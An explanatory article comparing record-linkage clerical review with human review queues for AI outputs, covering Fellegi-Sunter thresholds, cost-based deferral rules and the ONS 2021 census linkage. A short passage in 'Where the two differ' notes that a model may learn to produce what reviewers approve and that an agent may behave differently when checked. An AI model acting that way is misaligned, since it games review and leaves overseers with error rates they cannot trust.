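# Routing uncertain AI outputs to human review: lessons from record linkage

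## What do record linkage and AI review queues have in common?

Record linkage is the task of deciding which records in one or more files refer to the same person, household or business. Statistical agencies have used computers to do this for decades, with clerks reviewing the pairs that the computer cannot settle. Organisations that use AI systems to read documents or carry out tasks need a similar arrangement, since some outputs are good enough to use without review and others need a person to check them first.

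A census form and a survey form might both name Sarah Jones, female, with the same date of birth, but give postcodes in different towns. They may describe one woman who moved house between the two forms, or two women who share a name and date of birth. If 3,000 women called Sarah Jones live in the country and their birth dates are spread evenly over thirty years (about 11,000 days), the chance that another Sarah Jones shares this one's birth date is about one in four. Software can accept the pair as one person, reject it, or refer it to a clerk.

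An AI system might read an amount due of £1,780 from a blurred invoice on which the 8 could be a 3. The accounts department can pay £1,780, discard the reading, or have someone look at the page. As in record linkage, a machine has produced an answer with some evidence of how good it is, and a person's time costs more than the machine's.

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) decided in advance how to handle pairs like the two Sarah Joneses. Any pair of records that agreed on name, sex and birth date but had no supporting evidence from the address went to a clerk (Shipsey and Edwards, 2021, *Quality Control and Quality Assurance Strategy*). If several people had moved together from one address to another, the software could accept the match without a clerk, because a family moving together is good evidence that each member's two records belong to the same person.

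### Why agencies link records

Agencies usually link records to build mailing lists for surveys, remove duplicates, and study facts held in separate files (William Winkler, US Census Bureau, *Matching and Record Linkage*). Reusing existing tax or benefit records saves the cost of a new survey and spares the public another form. Linkage matters more as agencies rely less on the traditional census. The UK Statistics Authority's *Quality of admin data linkage* (2023) describes it as foundational to the system that will follow the census. New Zealand's statistics agency, Stats NZ, is developing population estimates from two linked administrative lists and expects linkage errors to bias them (*Estimating missed links between administrative data lists using dual systems estimation*, 2025).

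The damage is easiest to see in a census. Every census misses people, so ONS follows it with a smaller independent count, the Census Coverage Survey, and links the two. The classic calculation, which Tuoto (2016), in *Coverage issues in agriculture statistics when using administrative data*, sets out for Italian farms, is called dual system estimation:

estimated population = (census count × survey count) ÷ number found in both

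Suppose the census counted 900 people in an area, the survey counted 800, and 720 appear in both. The census caught 720 of the survey's 800 people, or 90%, so its 900 people are presumably 90% of a total population of 1,000. If the linkage misses eight true matches, it treats each of those eight people as two, so the overlap falls to 712 and the estimate rises to 1,011. If it instead makes eight false matches, each merging two people into one, the overlap rises to 728 and the estimate falls to 989.

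In 2021 ONS replaced the simple formula with a regression model, but the model was still fitted to the links. *Coverage estimation for Census 2021 in England and Wales* (2022) gives the example of a man whose characteristics imply a 95% chance of responding to the census. Each such man in the census gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.95, so he counts as about 1.053 people. False matches would make the census look more complete than it was, so the weight would be too small.

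The census count was 97% of the final estimate, so the adjustment was about 3%. Missing 1% of the matches inflates a dual system estimate by about 1%, a third of that adjustment. This is why the agency wanted fewer than 0.1% of its matches to be false and fewer than 0.25% of true matches to be missed.

Missed matches and false matches can also cancel out. Eight of each leave the overlap at 720 and the estimate at 1,000, though the individual links are still wrong. This helps a census office somewhat, but only if the errors fall evenly. Doidge, Christen and Harron report in *Quality assessment in data linkage* that linkage errors often vary with age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, so a total can be right while the figures for a subgroup are biased. Cancelling doesn't help a firm that has overpaid one supplier and underpaid another, because both payments are still wrong.

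### The stages of a linkage

Record linkage starts with cleaning the data. For the 2021 census, Shipsey and Edwards describe software that capitalised all text, reduced nicknames to a root (Jimmy becomes James) and split double-barrelled surnames into parts. It also set aside records that should not be compared, such as records of students at their out-of-term address.

The next step, blocking, limits the comparison to plausible pairs. In Winkler's example, two lists of 300,000 businesses each yield 90 billion possible pairs, and comparing only businesses with the same postal code cuts that to 30 million. But a true match never gets a score if its two records disagree on the blocking field. ONS blocked mainly on postcode, because about 98.5% of correct matches in 2011 had agreed on it, and relied on other stages to find the rest, including Sarah Jones. Document readers have a similar problem.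 If the software overlooks a line on an invoice, that line gets no confidence score and isn't sent to a reviewer.

Each surviving candidate pair then receives a match weight. For every field, *m* is the probability that the field agrees when the records describe the same person, and *u* is the probability that it agrees when they do not. Agreement adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the score, and disagreement adds log₂((1−*m*)/(1−*u*)), which is normally negative. If sex agrees in 99% of true matches and in half of all other pairs, agreement adds about 1 point. If the score included postcode, disagreement would subtract about 6 points, because only 1.5% of true matches disagree on postcode, while nearly all random pairs do. Adding the points assumes that the fields are independent, both among true matches and among other pairs. Ten points multiply the odds of a match by about 1,000.

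The software accepts pairs that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends those in between, the review band, to clerks. ONS also used fixed rules, such as exact agreement on full name, birth date, sex and postcode, to pick up the easy matches.

Clerical review works largely because the clerk has more information than the software had. According to ONS, clerks in 2021 could view the rest of the household, look up details such as occupation and marital status, and read an image of the paper form if there was one. Winkler says more generally that when records hold enough comparable information, a computer does at least as well as a trained clerk in all but the hardest cases, but when information is missing or contradictory, somebody has to obtain more. An accounts clerk who has only the same blurred, cropped image that the AI system was given is unlikely to improve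 on its reading without the purchase order or last month's invoice.

In the last stage, an audit, staff closely check random samples of accepted matches and unmatched records to estimate the two error rates. ONS met its targets in 2021.

Most of this sequence was in place by 1969. The term "record linkage" goes back to Halbert Dunn, who in 1946 imagined a "book of life" that would gather each person's records. *(Almost) all of entity resolution* recounts that Dunn saw the obstacle as logistical and thought an index would be enough if birth certificate numbers were widely used. They were not, and in 1959 Howard Newcombe and colleagues in Canada published the first computer method that did not need a unique number, in an article reprinted in *Record Linkage Techniques—1985* (Kilss and Alvey, 1985). Newcombe's team linked births in British Columbia in 1955 to a decade of marriages, scoring each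 pair by the odds that the couples were the same. A shared birthplace raised the score much more if it was Switzerland than if it was British Columbia. The team estimated that the procedure found about 98.3% of the possible links, with 0.7% spurious. To find scoring mistakes, they checked pairs scoring between −10 and +10 against the original registration forms, so this range was in effect a review band. In 1969, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, turned the approach into a formal theory with three possible decisions (link, non-link and possible link) and proved which rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided at given error rates.

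### Counting the errors

The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 candidate pairs, of which 600 are true matches.

| Decision by software | Same person | Different people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 495 | 5 | 500 |
| Send to a clerk | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Reject | 15 | 335 | 350 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The five wrong acceptances are false matches, and the 15 wrong rejections are missed matches. Precision is the share of accepted matches that are correct, here 495 out of 500, or 99%. Recall is the share of true matches found, 495 out of 600, or 82.5%. Passing a case to a person is deferral, and the software defers 15% of these pairs. The other 85% is its coverage. (In a census the same word means the share of the population that the census counted, as in Census Coverage Survey. From here on it has the first meaning unless the survey is the subject.)

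If the clerks judge all 150 of their pairs correctly, recall rises to 585 out of 600, or 97.5%, and precision rises slightly to 99.2%. The clerks can't correct the remaining 20 errors because the software never showed them those pairs. An AI review queue has the same limitation. If the system misreads an amount with high confidence, the wrong amount goes to payment without review.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is close to useless here. In the trial on 2011 data that Shipsey and Edwards report, the fixed rules linked about 530,000 of some 50 million candidate pairs. A program that rejected every pair would have been right about 99% of the time without finding any matches.

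For a given set of scores, raising precision usually lowers recall, and the right balance depends on the use. Doidge and colleagues note that missing a match is the worse mistake when tracing people who may have been exposed to an infection, while sending a letter to the wrong person is worse when writing to people about a sensitive health condition. Better scoring can ease the trade-off. Winkler compares two rounds of removing duplicates from the address list for the US farm census. In 1987, an improvised rule marked 6.6% of the records as duplicates and sent 28.9% to clerks, who spent 14,000 hours on them. In 1992, software built on Fellegi and Sunter's model marked 12.8% and sent 19.7% to clerks, who spent 6,500 hours on them. Together, the software and clerks found one and a half times as many duplicates as in 1987.

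Better software also enabled a linkage that clerks could not have done accurately enough by hand. Winkler (2018), in *Cleaning and Using Administrative Lists*, recalls an estimate that manually matching the US census to its follow-up survey would take 3,000 people six months, and that 5% of the matches would be false. The population estimate required a false match rate of at most 0.5%. With software, about 200 people finished in six weeks, and the false match rate was at most 0.2%.

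Linkage thresholds work much like selective prediction in machine learning, where a model answers only when its confidence passes a set level. Researchers compare the model's error rate on the cases it answers with its coverage, the share of all cases it answers.

Learning to defer means training a system to assign each case to itself or to a person, using examples of how well each performs. Such a system may keep a hard case if the person would probably do worse on it. If an invoice is too blurred for anyone to read, sending it to a clerk wastes the clerk's time, and it makes more sense to ask the supplier for another copy.

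### Where the two differ

A clerk can answer yes or no when asked whether two records describe the same person, but what counts as a match still has to be defined. In the 2021 rehearsals, clerks hesitated to match households at "33" and "33A" until ONS decided that a shared postcode was enough for its purposes. Checking an invoice amount is nearly as clear-cut, although a reviewer who rejects £1,780 must also supply the right figure. A contract summary is harder to judge because it can be mostly right, or right but misleading, and two competent reviewers may disagree with no fact to settle the matter.

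A census linkage also works on a closed batch. ONS planned a tuning period from June to August 2021, before the live matching, to test its rules and set its thresholds on part of the data. A doubtful pair could wait for a clerk, and a record that one stage failed to match could be tried again at the next. Invoices, by contrast, keep arriving, and their layouts change, as does the model that reads them, so a threshold that worked in March may not work in September. Delay also matters when a supplier is waiting to be paid. If an AI agent has already sent an email or deleted a file, it is too late for a reviewer to approve the action.

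Finally, checking records does not change them. ONS fed its clerks' verdicts back into the scoring, but the information on Sarah Jones's two forms stayed the same. In an AI review queue, people who submit documents can learn which ones get through without review, and a model trained on reviewers' verdicts may get better at producing whatever reviewers approve. An agent may also behave differently when there are signs that someone is checking, in which case the error rate on the checked cases will understate the rate on the others.

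## Why use two thresholds with a review band between them?

With one threshold, software has to classify every candidate pair as a match or a non-match, so it can reduce one kind of error only by allowing more of the other. With two thresholds, an agency can limit both kinds of error if clerks review the pairs that score between them. Fellegi and Sunter's 1969 paper, which Kilss and Alvey reprint, shows where to set the thresholds so that clerks review as few pairs as possible for any two error rates the agency chooses.

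### The Fellegi-Sunter rule

Suppose software compares the surname, birth date and postcode in two records, and notes only whether each one agrees. A pair of records can then show eight agreement patterns, from all three fields agreeing to none. Each pattern has an m-probability, the chance that a true match shows it, and a u-probability, the chance that a non-match does. A higher likelihood ratio, m/u, is stronger evidence of a match. The match weight is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, so it ranks the patterns in the same order.

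The agency sets a limit μ on the share of non-matches that the software may accept, and a limit λ on the share of true matches that it may reject. The software lists the patterns from the highest ratio to the lowest. It accepts patterns from the top down until the next one would take their total u-probability above μ. It then rejects patterns from the bottom up until the next one would take their total m-probability above λ, and sends the rest to clerks for review.

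Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same two error rates and the same comparisons sends a smaller share of pairs to review than the two-threshold rule. Software that makes finer comparisons, such as telling a misspelt surname from a different one, may need fewer reviews.

### An example with three fields

Suppose surname, birth date and postcode agree in 95%, 97% and 85% of true matches, and in 1%, 0.3% and 0.2% of non-matches. If the fields are independent, the probability of each pattern of agreement is the product of the field probabilities. Two records of a woman who changed her surname but not her address will agree on birth date and postcode only. The probability of that pattern is m = 0.05 × 0.97 × 0.85 = 0.041225 among true matches and u = 0.99 × 0.003 × 0.002 = 0.00000594 among non-matches. The decisions in the table follow from limits of 0.00001 on false matches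 and 0.005 on missed matches.

| Fields that agree | m | u | m/u | Match weight | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.783275 | 0.00000006 | 13 million | 23.6 | Accept |
| Birth date, postcode | 0.041225 | 0.00000594 | 6,940 | 12.8 | Accept |
| Surname, birth date | 0.138225 | 0.00002994 | 4,617 | 12.2 | Review |
| Surname, postcode | 0.024225 | 0.00001994 | 1,215 | 10.2 | Review |
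| Birth date only | 0.007275 | 0.00296406 | 2.5 | 1.3 | Review |
| Postcode only | 0.001275 | 0.00197406 | 0.65 | −0.6 | Review |
| Surname only | 0.004275 | 0.00995006 | 0.43 | −1.2 | Reject |
| None | 0.000225 | 0.98505594 | 0.0002 | −12.1 | Reject |

The u-probabilities of the top two patterns add up to 0.000006. Accepting the third would raise the total to about 0.000036, well over the limit. The m-probabilities of the bottom two patterns add up to 0.0045, and rejecting a third would raise the total to 0.005775. That leaves four patterns for review, covering about 17% of true matches and 0.5% of non-matches.

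Sarah Jones, whose two forms agreed on name and birth date but not on postcode, falls in the third row. With these figures, two different people are five times as likely to share a surname as a postcode, so agreement on postcode is better evidence that two forms belong to the same person. That is why a changed address goes to a clerk and a changed surname does not.

### Why no other rule does better

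Accepting a pattern uses up part of the limit on false matches (its u) and spares some true matches from review (its m). Accepting the patterns with the highest m/u first therefore spares the most true matches within that limit.

Suppose the software accepted pairs with the surname and birth date pattern instead of the birth date and postcode pattern. For the same 0.00000594 addition to the false-match rate, only 2.7% of true matches would avoid review, down from 4.1%. The share of true matches that the software rejects is fixed at λ, so accepting fewer true matches sends more of them to a clerk.

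The same argument works from the other end of the list. Rejecting a pattern uses up some of the allowed missed matches and spares non-matches from review, so the best patterns to reject are those with the lowest m/u. The rule minimises review among true matches and, separately, among non-matches, so it minimises review for any mixture of the two. Fellegi and Sunter point out that their theorem therefore does not include the proportion of true matches among the candidate pairs.

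The budget argument is exact only if the software can use the whole budget. In the example, 0.000004 of the false-match limit is left over, but accepting every pair with the next pattern would use 0.00002994. The full rule uses the remainder by accepting pairs with that pattern at random, with a probability of 0.000004 ÷ 0.00002994, or about 13%. Likewise, it randomly rejects about 39% of the pairs that agree only on postcode.

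With randomisation, an agency might link one pair and send an identical one to a clerk, which it might find hard to explain. It can avoid randomising, because Fellegi and Sunter also show that any two thresholds are optimal for the error rates they produce. Without randomisation, the example has error rates of 0.000006 and 0.0045, and no other rule achieves those two rates with less review.

If the error limits are loose enough, the accepted and rejected patterns meet and the review band disappears. Here that happens once the agency tolerates error rates of 0.000056 for false matches and 0.01305 for missed matches. It can then accept the top four patterns and reject the bottom four without sending any to clerks.

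The review band is the smallest possible under the theorem, but it may still be enormous. Without birth dates, agreement on both surname and postcode would have a u-probability of 0.00002, and disagreement on both would have an m-probability of 0.0075. Both exceed their limits, so every pair would go to review. A similar problem occurred on a smaller scale in the 1990 US census, when clerical work jumped in three regions in one week. Winkler, in *Machine Learning and Record Linkage*, explains that two data-entry workers had found a way round the checks on year of birth, so the software could not compare their records on age. The loss of age mattered because often only name and age distinguish people in the same household, and some records had no name.

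### An error limit is not a precision target

A limit of 0.00001 applies to each non-match, so it is less strict than it looks when there are many non-matches, as there usually are. For example, the candidate pairs might include 10,000 true matches and 10 million non-matches.

| Fields that agree | True matches | Non-matches | Chance that a pair is a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 7,833 | 0.6 | 99.99% |
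| Birth date, postcode | 412 | 59 | 87% |
| Surname, birth date | 1,382 | 299 | 82% |
| Surname, postcode | 242 | 199 | 55% |
| Birth date only | 73 | 29,641 | 0.2% |
| Postcode only | 13 | 19,741 | 0.06% |
| Surname only | 43 | 99,501 | 0.04% |
| None | 2 | 9,850,559 | Under 0.0001% |

The software accepts 8,245 true matches and about 60 false ones, a precision of 99.3%. It sends about 51,600 pairs to review, of which only 1,710 are true matches.

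If both files become ten times as large, the true matches increase tenfold, but the non-matches increase a hundredfold because every record in one file can pair with every record in the other. The software then accepts 82,450 true matches and 6,000 false ones. Precision falls to 93.2%, even though the thresholds haven't changed and both error rates are still within their limits.

An agency that wants a given precision, q, has to work backwards from the number of non-matches:

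μ ≤ (true matches accepted ÷ non-matches) × (1 − q) ÷ q

For the original files, a precision of 99.9% requires μ to be no more than about 0.0000008. Only pairs that agree on all three fields then qualify for acceptance. The change sends another 472 pairs to clerks, an increase of less than 1%, and cuts the expected number of false matches accepted from 60 to fewer than one. The original limit was a poor choice because it let the software accept a group of pairs in which one in eight was wrong.

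Published error rates are easy to misread for the same reason. Winkler defines the false match rate as the share of accepted pairs that are wrong, whereas Fellegi and Sunter's μ is the share of non-matches that the software accepts. The 60 false matches are 0.7% of accepted pairs and 0.0006% of non-matches.

### Setting the thresholds by cost

Error limits also don't reflect what a review is worth. In the example, clerks would read about 49,500 pairs that agree only on birth date or only on postcode, and find about 86 true matches. At £4 a review, each match would cost about £2,300 to find.

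Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, set out the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can decline to answer. The system should answer when the expected cost of a mistake is no greater than the cost of declining. If a person takes over the declined cases and sometimes gets them wrong, the system should accept its own output when

(1 − p)c ≤ r + ec

where *p* is the probability that the output is right, *c* the cost of an error, *r* the cost of a review, and *e* the chance that an error remains after review. The left side is the expected cost of accepting the output and the right side is the expected cost of reviewing it. Rearranged, the rule is to accept when *p* is at least 1 − *e* − *r*/*c*.

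Suppose correcting a wrong invoice payment costs a firm £200, checking an invoice costs £4, and 1% of checked invoices are still wrong. If the probability *p* that the software's reading is correct is 0.97, accepting the reading costs £6 on average, and so does checking it (£4 for the check and £2 for the remaining errors). The firm should therefore review every reading with *p* below 0.97. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold would rise to 0.98, because a better reviewer is worth consulting more often. If 5% of checked invoices were still wrong, the threshold would fall to 0.93.

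Recent research on deferral uses the same comparison. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule, which is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests a deferral cost equal to a fixed cost plus a weighted term for the expert's errors, which is *r* + *ec* in different notation. The reviewer can also be a second model, as in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), where deferral is worthwhile if it reduces the expected error by more than the cost of using the second model. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lets *e* change over time, because people's accuracy varies.

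The value of a review therefore depends on how much the reviewer improves on the software, and in a hard case the improvement may be small. Suppose the software gives a 60% chance that it has read a blurred invoice correctly, and a clerk looking at the same image would still be wrong 39% of the time. Accepting the reading costs £80 on average and reviewing it costs £82, including £4 for the review itself, so the review isn't worthwhile. Resnick raises a similar doubt about record linkage in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*: it is unclear that clerks' judgement improves on the match weight unless they bring new data to a pair.

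Record linkage software chooses between two outputs, so the cost rule gives two thresholds. If both kinds of error cost £200 and *p* is now the probability that a pair is a match, the software should accept the pair when *p* is 0.97 or above, reject it when *p* is 0.03 or below, and otherwise send it to review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) covers this symmetrical case, with a fixed cost for declining to decide. If declining costs a fifth as much as an error, the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.2. If it costs half as much, the review band vanishes, because the likelier of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

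The proportion of true matches matters here, although the theorem did not depend on it. The odds that a pair is a match equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds before any comparison, which are 1 to 1,000 in the example. Probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 then correspond to match weights of about 15 and 5. With one true match for every 100 non-matches, both thresholds would be about 3.3 points lower.

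The next table applies three policies to the example. It uses the same costs and assumes that clerks get 1% of all reviewed pairs wrong.

| Policy | Pairs reviewed | False matches | Missed matches | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no review | 0 | 559 | 131 | £138,000 |
| Limits of 0.00001 and 0.005 | 51,590 | 559 | 62 | £331,000 |
| Thresholds set by cost | 2,595 | 6 | 151 | £42,000 |

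The second row shows how much depends on the theorem's assumption that review is error-free. The software accepts only 60 false matches, but clerks who wrongly accept 1% of nearly 50,000 non-matches add another 499. The agency ends up with as many false matches as it would with one threshold and no clerks. Clerks would probably wrongly accept fewer than 1% of pairs that share only a birth date, but even if they made no mistakes, the policy would cost £227,000, more than having no review.

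Error limits can still be reasonable for a census, where one missed match can matter far more than £200. Fellegi and Sunter themselves suggested choosing the limits by weighing the losses from each kind of error against the losses from review. Benjamin Tepping of the US Census Bureau had gone further in 1968, in a paper that Kilss and Alvey also reprint. Tepping wanted to match magazine orders to a subscriber list, and one publisher's staff estimated the cost of each of five possible actions, both for pairs that matched and for pairs that didn't. For instance, they estimated that treating a non-match as a match cost $6.01 and treating a match as a non-match cost $2.59.

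The three thresholds were match probabilities of 0.92, 0.64 and 0.19, where the cheapest action changed. One intermediate action cost 77 cents whether or not the pair matched, and was never the cheapest. On a sample of about 10,000 orders, using these thresholds instead of the publisher's intuitive rule reduced the estimated cost from $1,800 to about $950, assuming the people who checked the sample judged it correctly.

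An organisation that can't assign a cost to errors can use either of two alternatives to the cost-based rule, both described in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021). It can maximise coverage while capping the error rate among accepted cases, or minimise that error rate while keeping coverage above a set minimum. The cap is in effect a precision target, so it avoids the problem with μ.

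All these versions rely on *p*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class to address this.

### When fields depend on each other

The theorem requires only the correct m and u for each pattern, so the fields don't have to be independent. With many fields, there are too many patterns to estimate one by one, so software calculates m and u by multiplying probabilities for the individual fields, which assumes that the fields are independent.

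The assumption is often false. Resnick notes that two different people who share a first name are more likely than chance to share a surname, because names vary by ethnicity. Relatives share surnames and addresses. Suppose the 10,000 people in the example include 30 pairs of twins who share a surname and live together. Each pair produces two non-matches that agree on all three fields, because each twin's record in the first file can be compared with the other twin's record in the second. That makes 60 such non-matches, compared with the 0.6 predicted by multiplication. The software would accept about 120 false matches in total, exceeding the limit of 100, but it would still calculate 60.

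Fellegi and Sunter replied that linkage is quite robust to such dependence if the files hold enough identifying information, even though the weights lose their meaning as probabilities. Lee, Zhang and Kim (2020), in *Maximum entropy classification for record linkage*, cite later work by Winkler that also found results robust. The claim is plausible for the ranking, because agreement on all three fields remains the best evidence of a match, with or without twins. It is much less reassuring about the error rates, which determine where the thresholds go.

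One repair is to add a field that separates the troublesome cases, as first name does for twins. Another is to model the dependence. Resnick multiplies the odds of each agreement pattern by a factor for every two fields that agree, so four fields need six factors, and estimates these along with the m- and u-probabilities. The method covers dependence only among non-matches and only between two fields at a time, and Resnick tested it on simulated pairs. Tepping avoided assuming independence by sorting pairs into 52 classes and having people judge how many in each class were matches, but this takes many judgments.

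### When one person can match only once

The rule classifies each pair separately. But if neither file contains duplicates, a record can have at most one match, so accepting one pair rules out any other pair that includes either record. Sadinle (2016) argues in *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* that the theorem's conditions therefore fail in practice, because the right decision about a pair depends on more than that pair's agreement pattern.

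In Sadinle's example, one file lists a John Doe born in 1990, with no day or month recorded. The other lists John M. Doe, John H. Doe and John G. Doe, all born in 1990. Each pair may look good enough to accept, so the software might link all three. But if the three are equally likely to be the match, any link has at least a two in three chance of being wrong.

Matthew Jaro's repair, from 1989, is to choose the best set of pairs before applying the thresholds. Suppose records A1 and A2 in one file could match B1 and B2 in the other, with these weights:

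| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 12 | 11 |
| A2 | 10 | 2 |

With an upper threshold of 9, the original rule accepts three pairs, which can't all be correct if each record has at most one match. Accepting the pair with the highest weight first would link A1 to B1 and leave A2 with B2, for a total of 14. Jaro's method instead finds the combination with the highest total, 21, which links A1 to B2 and A2 to B1. The software then applies the usual thresholds to those two pairs, because even the best combination can include weak ones. Sadinle proves that this combination is the most likely one if the comparisons are independent given the true matches. But the method doesn't help in the John Doe example, where three combinations are equally good and it has to pick one.

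Sadinle's own solution builds the restriction into the model. The method decides which record in the first file, if any, matches a given record in the second, rather than whether two records match. It estimates a probability for each possible answer and chooses the one with the lowest expected loss. Leaving the record for a clerk is also an option, with its own loss, as in Chow's rule. Linking a record to the wrong person when the right one is in the file can have the largest loss, because the right person's record then can't be matched correctly either. In Sadinle's tests, the method outperformed the traditional one.

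The drawback is computing time. *(Almost) all of entity resolution* describes a workaround in which a simpler linkage narrows down the pairs before the full model handles those that remain. Free software exists, and *Bayesian Record Linkage with Application to Chinese Immigrants in Raleigh-Durham (ChIRDU) Study* (2023) used it to link the study's participants to InfoUSA, a commercial database.

Lee and colleagues make a similar criticism and add that the classical method gives no measure of uncertainty for the final set of links. Their alternative allows each record only one link and uses estimates of the remaining errors to decide how many links to make. It also removes clerical review, which saves the clerks' time but loses anything they might have found in the rest of the household or on the original form.

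## How do statistical agencies choose their thresholds?

The rules for placing thresholds assume that an agency knows how often true matches and non-matches produce each score. In practice, agencies usually estimate this by having people label some of their own data. The 2021 census linkage in England and Wales is a good example because ONS published both its plan and an account of what it did.

ONS had error targets equivalent to a precision of 99.90% and a recall of 99.75%. In 2019 it tried its latest automatic methods on the 2011 data, where the true matches were already known, and varied the threshold, the score needed to accept a pair. Lowering the threshold found more true matches, but precision fell below 99.90% before recall reached 99.75%, so no threshold met both targets. The 2019 methods had a recall of 90%, compared with 70% for the 2011 methods on the same data, with no loss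 of precision. ONS and the Alan Turing Institute, a British data science institute, also considered alternatives such as decision trees and concluded that none was better for this data.

Fully automated linkage also produced too many false matches. One such linkage of the 2011 files, reported in *Proceedings of Statistics Canada Symposium 2016* (2016), made 619,458 links, of which 0.22%, or about 1,360, were false. The precision target would have allowed about 620. ONS therefore needed clerks to review some pairs, and had to decide which scores would require review.

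### Labelling pairs across the range of scores

Under Shipsey and Edwards's plan, staff would sample pairs from the whole range of scores, and clerks would classify each pair as a match or a non-match. Staff would then set the upper threshold high enough to be certain that every pair above it was a match. The plan aimed for less than 0.01% of automatic matches to be false, a tenth of the overall allowance. That left most of the allowance for the clerks, whom ONS expected to make most of the mistakes.

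Cleaton, Hall and colleagues (2024) give results from this kind of sampling in *A case study of using Splink*. They used Splink, a free linkage program from the UK Ministry of Justice, to search the 2021 census for people who had responded twice. Clerks then reviewed a sample of 1,000 records from each of 12 score ranges. The table leaves out the three lowest ranges, where fewer than 0.5% were duplicates.

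| Match score | Confirmed as duplicates |
|---|---|
| 40 or more | 99.45% |
| 30 to 40 | 98.80% |
| 25 to 30 | 98.90% |
| 20 to 25 | 92.81% |
| 15 to 20 | 77.46% |
| 10 to 15 | 45.90% |
| 5 to 10 | 14.90% |
| 0 to 5 | 3.47% |
| −5 to 0 | 0.57% |

An agency can read its thresholds off such a table. If it used the cost-based thresholds from the earlier example, which were match probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, it would accept scores of 25 or more, reject scores below 0, and review the rest.

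If an agency required 99.9% of the pairs in a range to be correct before accepting that range automatically, it could not accept any of the ranges. It would also need larger samples, because even a sample of 1,000 pairs with no errors is compatible with an error rate of 0.3%.

The table also shows why the labels are necessary. Splink's score starts from the odds of a match before any comparison, so a score of 10 should mean odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the pair is a match. But clerks confirmed fewer than half of the records scoring between 10 and 15.

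### Learning from clerks' decisions

Clerks' decisions can also improve the scores. ONS first estimated its m-probabilities from the pairs that its fixed rules had matched. It estimated the u-probabilities from a random sample of pairs, so new matches did not affect them.

Pairs that pass a strict rule are bound to agree on most fields, so m-probabilities based on them alone will probably be too high. Suppose forenames agree in 99% of 9,000 rule-based matches, but in only 60% of 1,000 further matches that clerks find. Including the clerks' matches lowers the m-probability for forename from 0.99 to 0.951. If u is 0.01, the penalty for a disagreement on forename shrinks from 6.6 points to 4.3. Some true matches with misspelt forenames that scored below the threshold will now score above it.

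Clerks can't label every pair, so Shipsey and Edwards planned to use active learning, in which the software selects the pairs whose labels would improve it most. ONS had found that starting with the most uncertain pairs, in the middle of the review band, worked best. New data would arrive each week of the tuning period, and clerks would classify the hardest pairs until the probabilities stabilised. *2021 Census to Census Coverage Survey Matching Results* (Tomlin and Edwards, 2022) confirms that ONS used active learning to improve the probabilities as clerks made matches.

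An agency still needs the sample from across the whole range of scores. The upper threshold depends on how often the software is wrong about easy pairs, and the agency can't measure that from a batch of pairs chosen for being difficult.

### The trial thresholds

In a trial on the 2011 data, David Edwards of ONS set the lower threshold at 15.5 and the upper at 27. About 288,000 pairs scored between the two, most of them close to the upper threshold. About 81% scored between 25 and 27, 14% between 15.5 and 17, and only 5% between 17 and 25. No pair scored between 21.5 and 23.5. The scores were probably uneven because the software scored only four fields (forename, surname, birth date and sex), so only certain totals were common.

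Some threshold changes therefore affect far more pairs than others. Lowering the upper threshold from 27 to 26.5 would have moved about 149,000 pairs out of the review band, but lowering it from 23.5 to 21.5 would have moved none.

Edwards chose 27 as the upper threshold because the scores and the fixed rules almost always agreed above it. Only 185 pairs scored above 27 without satisfying a rule, compared with 3,173 between 26.5 and 27. The choice of 15.5 as the lower threshold depended partly on the clerks' time. They were to check every pair that satisfied a rule but scored below this threshold, and raising it to 17 would have given them over 15,000 more pairs to check.

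### Checking the scores against fixed rules

Not all the fixed rules demanded exact agreement. One required the same birth date, sex and postcode but allowed small differences in the names. Applying both the rules and the scores to every candidate pair gives six possible results. Shipsey and Edwards report these counts from the trial, with the planned treatment of each group:

| Match score | Satisfies a rule | Satisfies no rule |
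|---|---|---|
| Above 27 | 306,085: accept | 185: review all |
| 15.5 to 27 | 221,430: accept, check a sample | 66,637: review |
| Below 15.5 | 3,109: review all | 49,490,693: reject |

If only the scores had been used, clerks would have had to review all 288,000 pairs in the middle row. With the rules as a second check, they would review about 70,000 pairs, including the 3,294 on which the two methods gave contradictory results, plus a sample of the accepted pairs.

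Edwards tested whether agreement was a safe reason to accept a pair. About 4,000 of the 306,085 pairs in the top left cell were missing from the official 2011 matches, so they might have been false. Clerks checked 500 of them and found all were correct. Among the pairs in the review band that satisfied a rule, similar checks found eight false matches. Seven were among the 15,824 pairs scoring below 17, and one was among about 205,000 scoring above 25. So even when a pair satisfied a rule, a low score still indicated a higher risk of a false match.

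The two methods are less independent than they may appear in the table. Both compare names, birth dates and sex, so an error in those fields can cause both to go wrong. The first m-probabilities also came from pairs that the rules had matched. Two AI models can likewise extract the same wrong amount from a blurred invoice. Agreement between two checks is better evidence when the second uses information the first did not, such as the purchase order.

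### What changed in the live run

Under the overall plan of May 2021, software would automatically accept pairs that scored above the upper threshold, although the quality checks in the same document would have had clerks review any that satisfied no rule. ONS dropped the upper threshold in the live run, explaining that even the highest-scoring pairs included a small number of false matches. Among pairs that satisfied no rule, clerks reviewed all those that scored above a single threshold, and the software discarded those below it.

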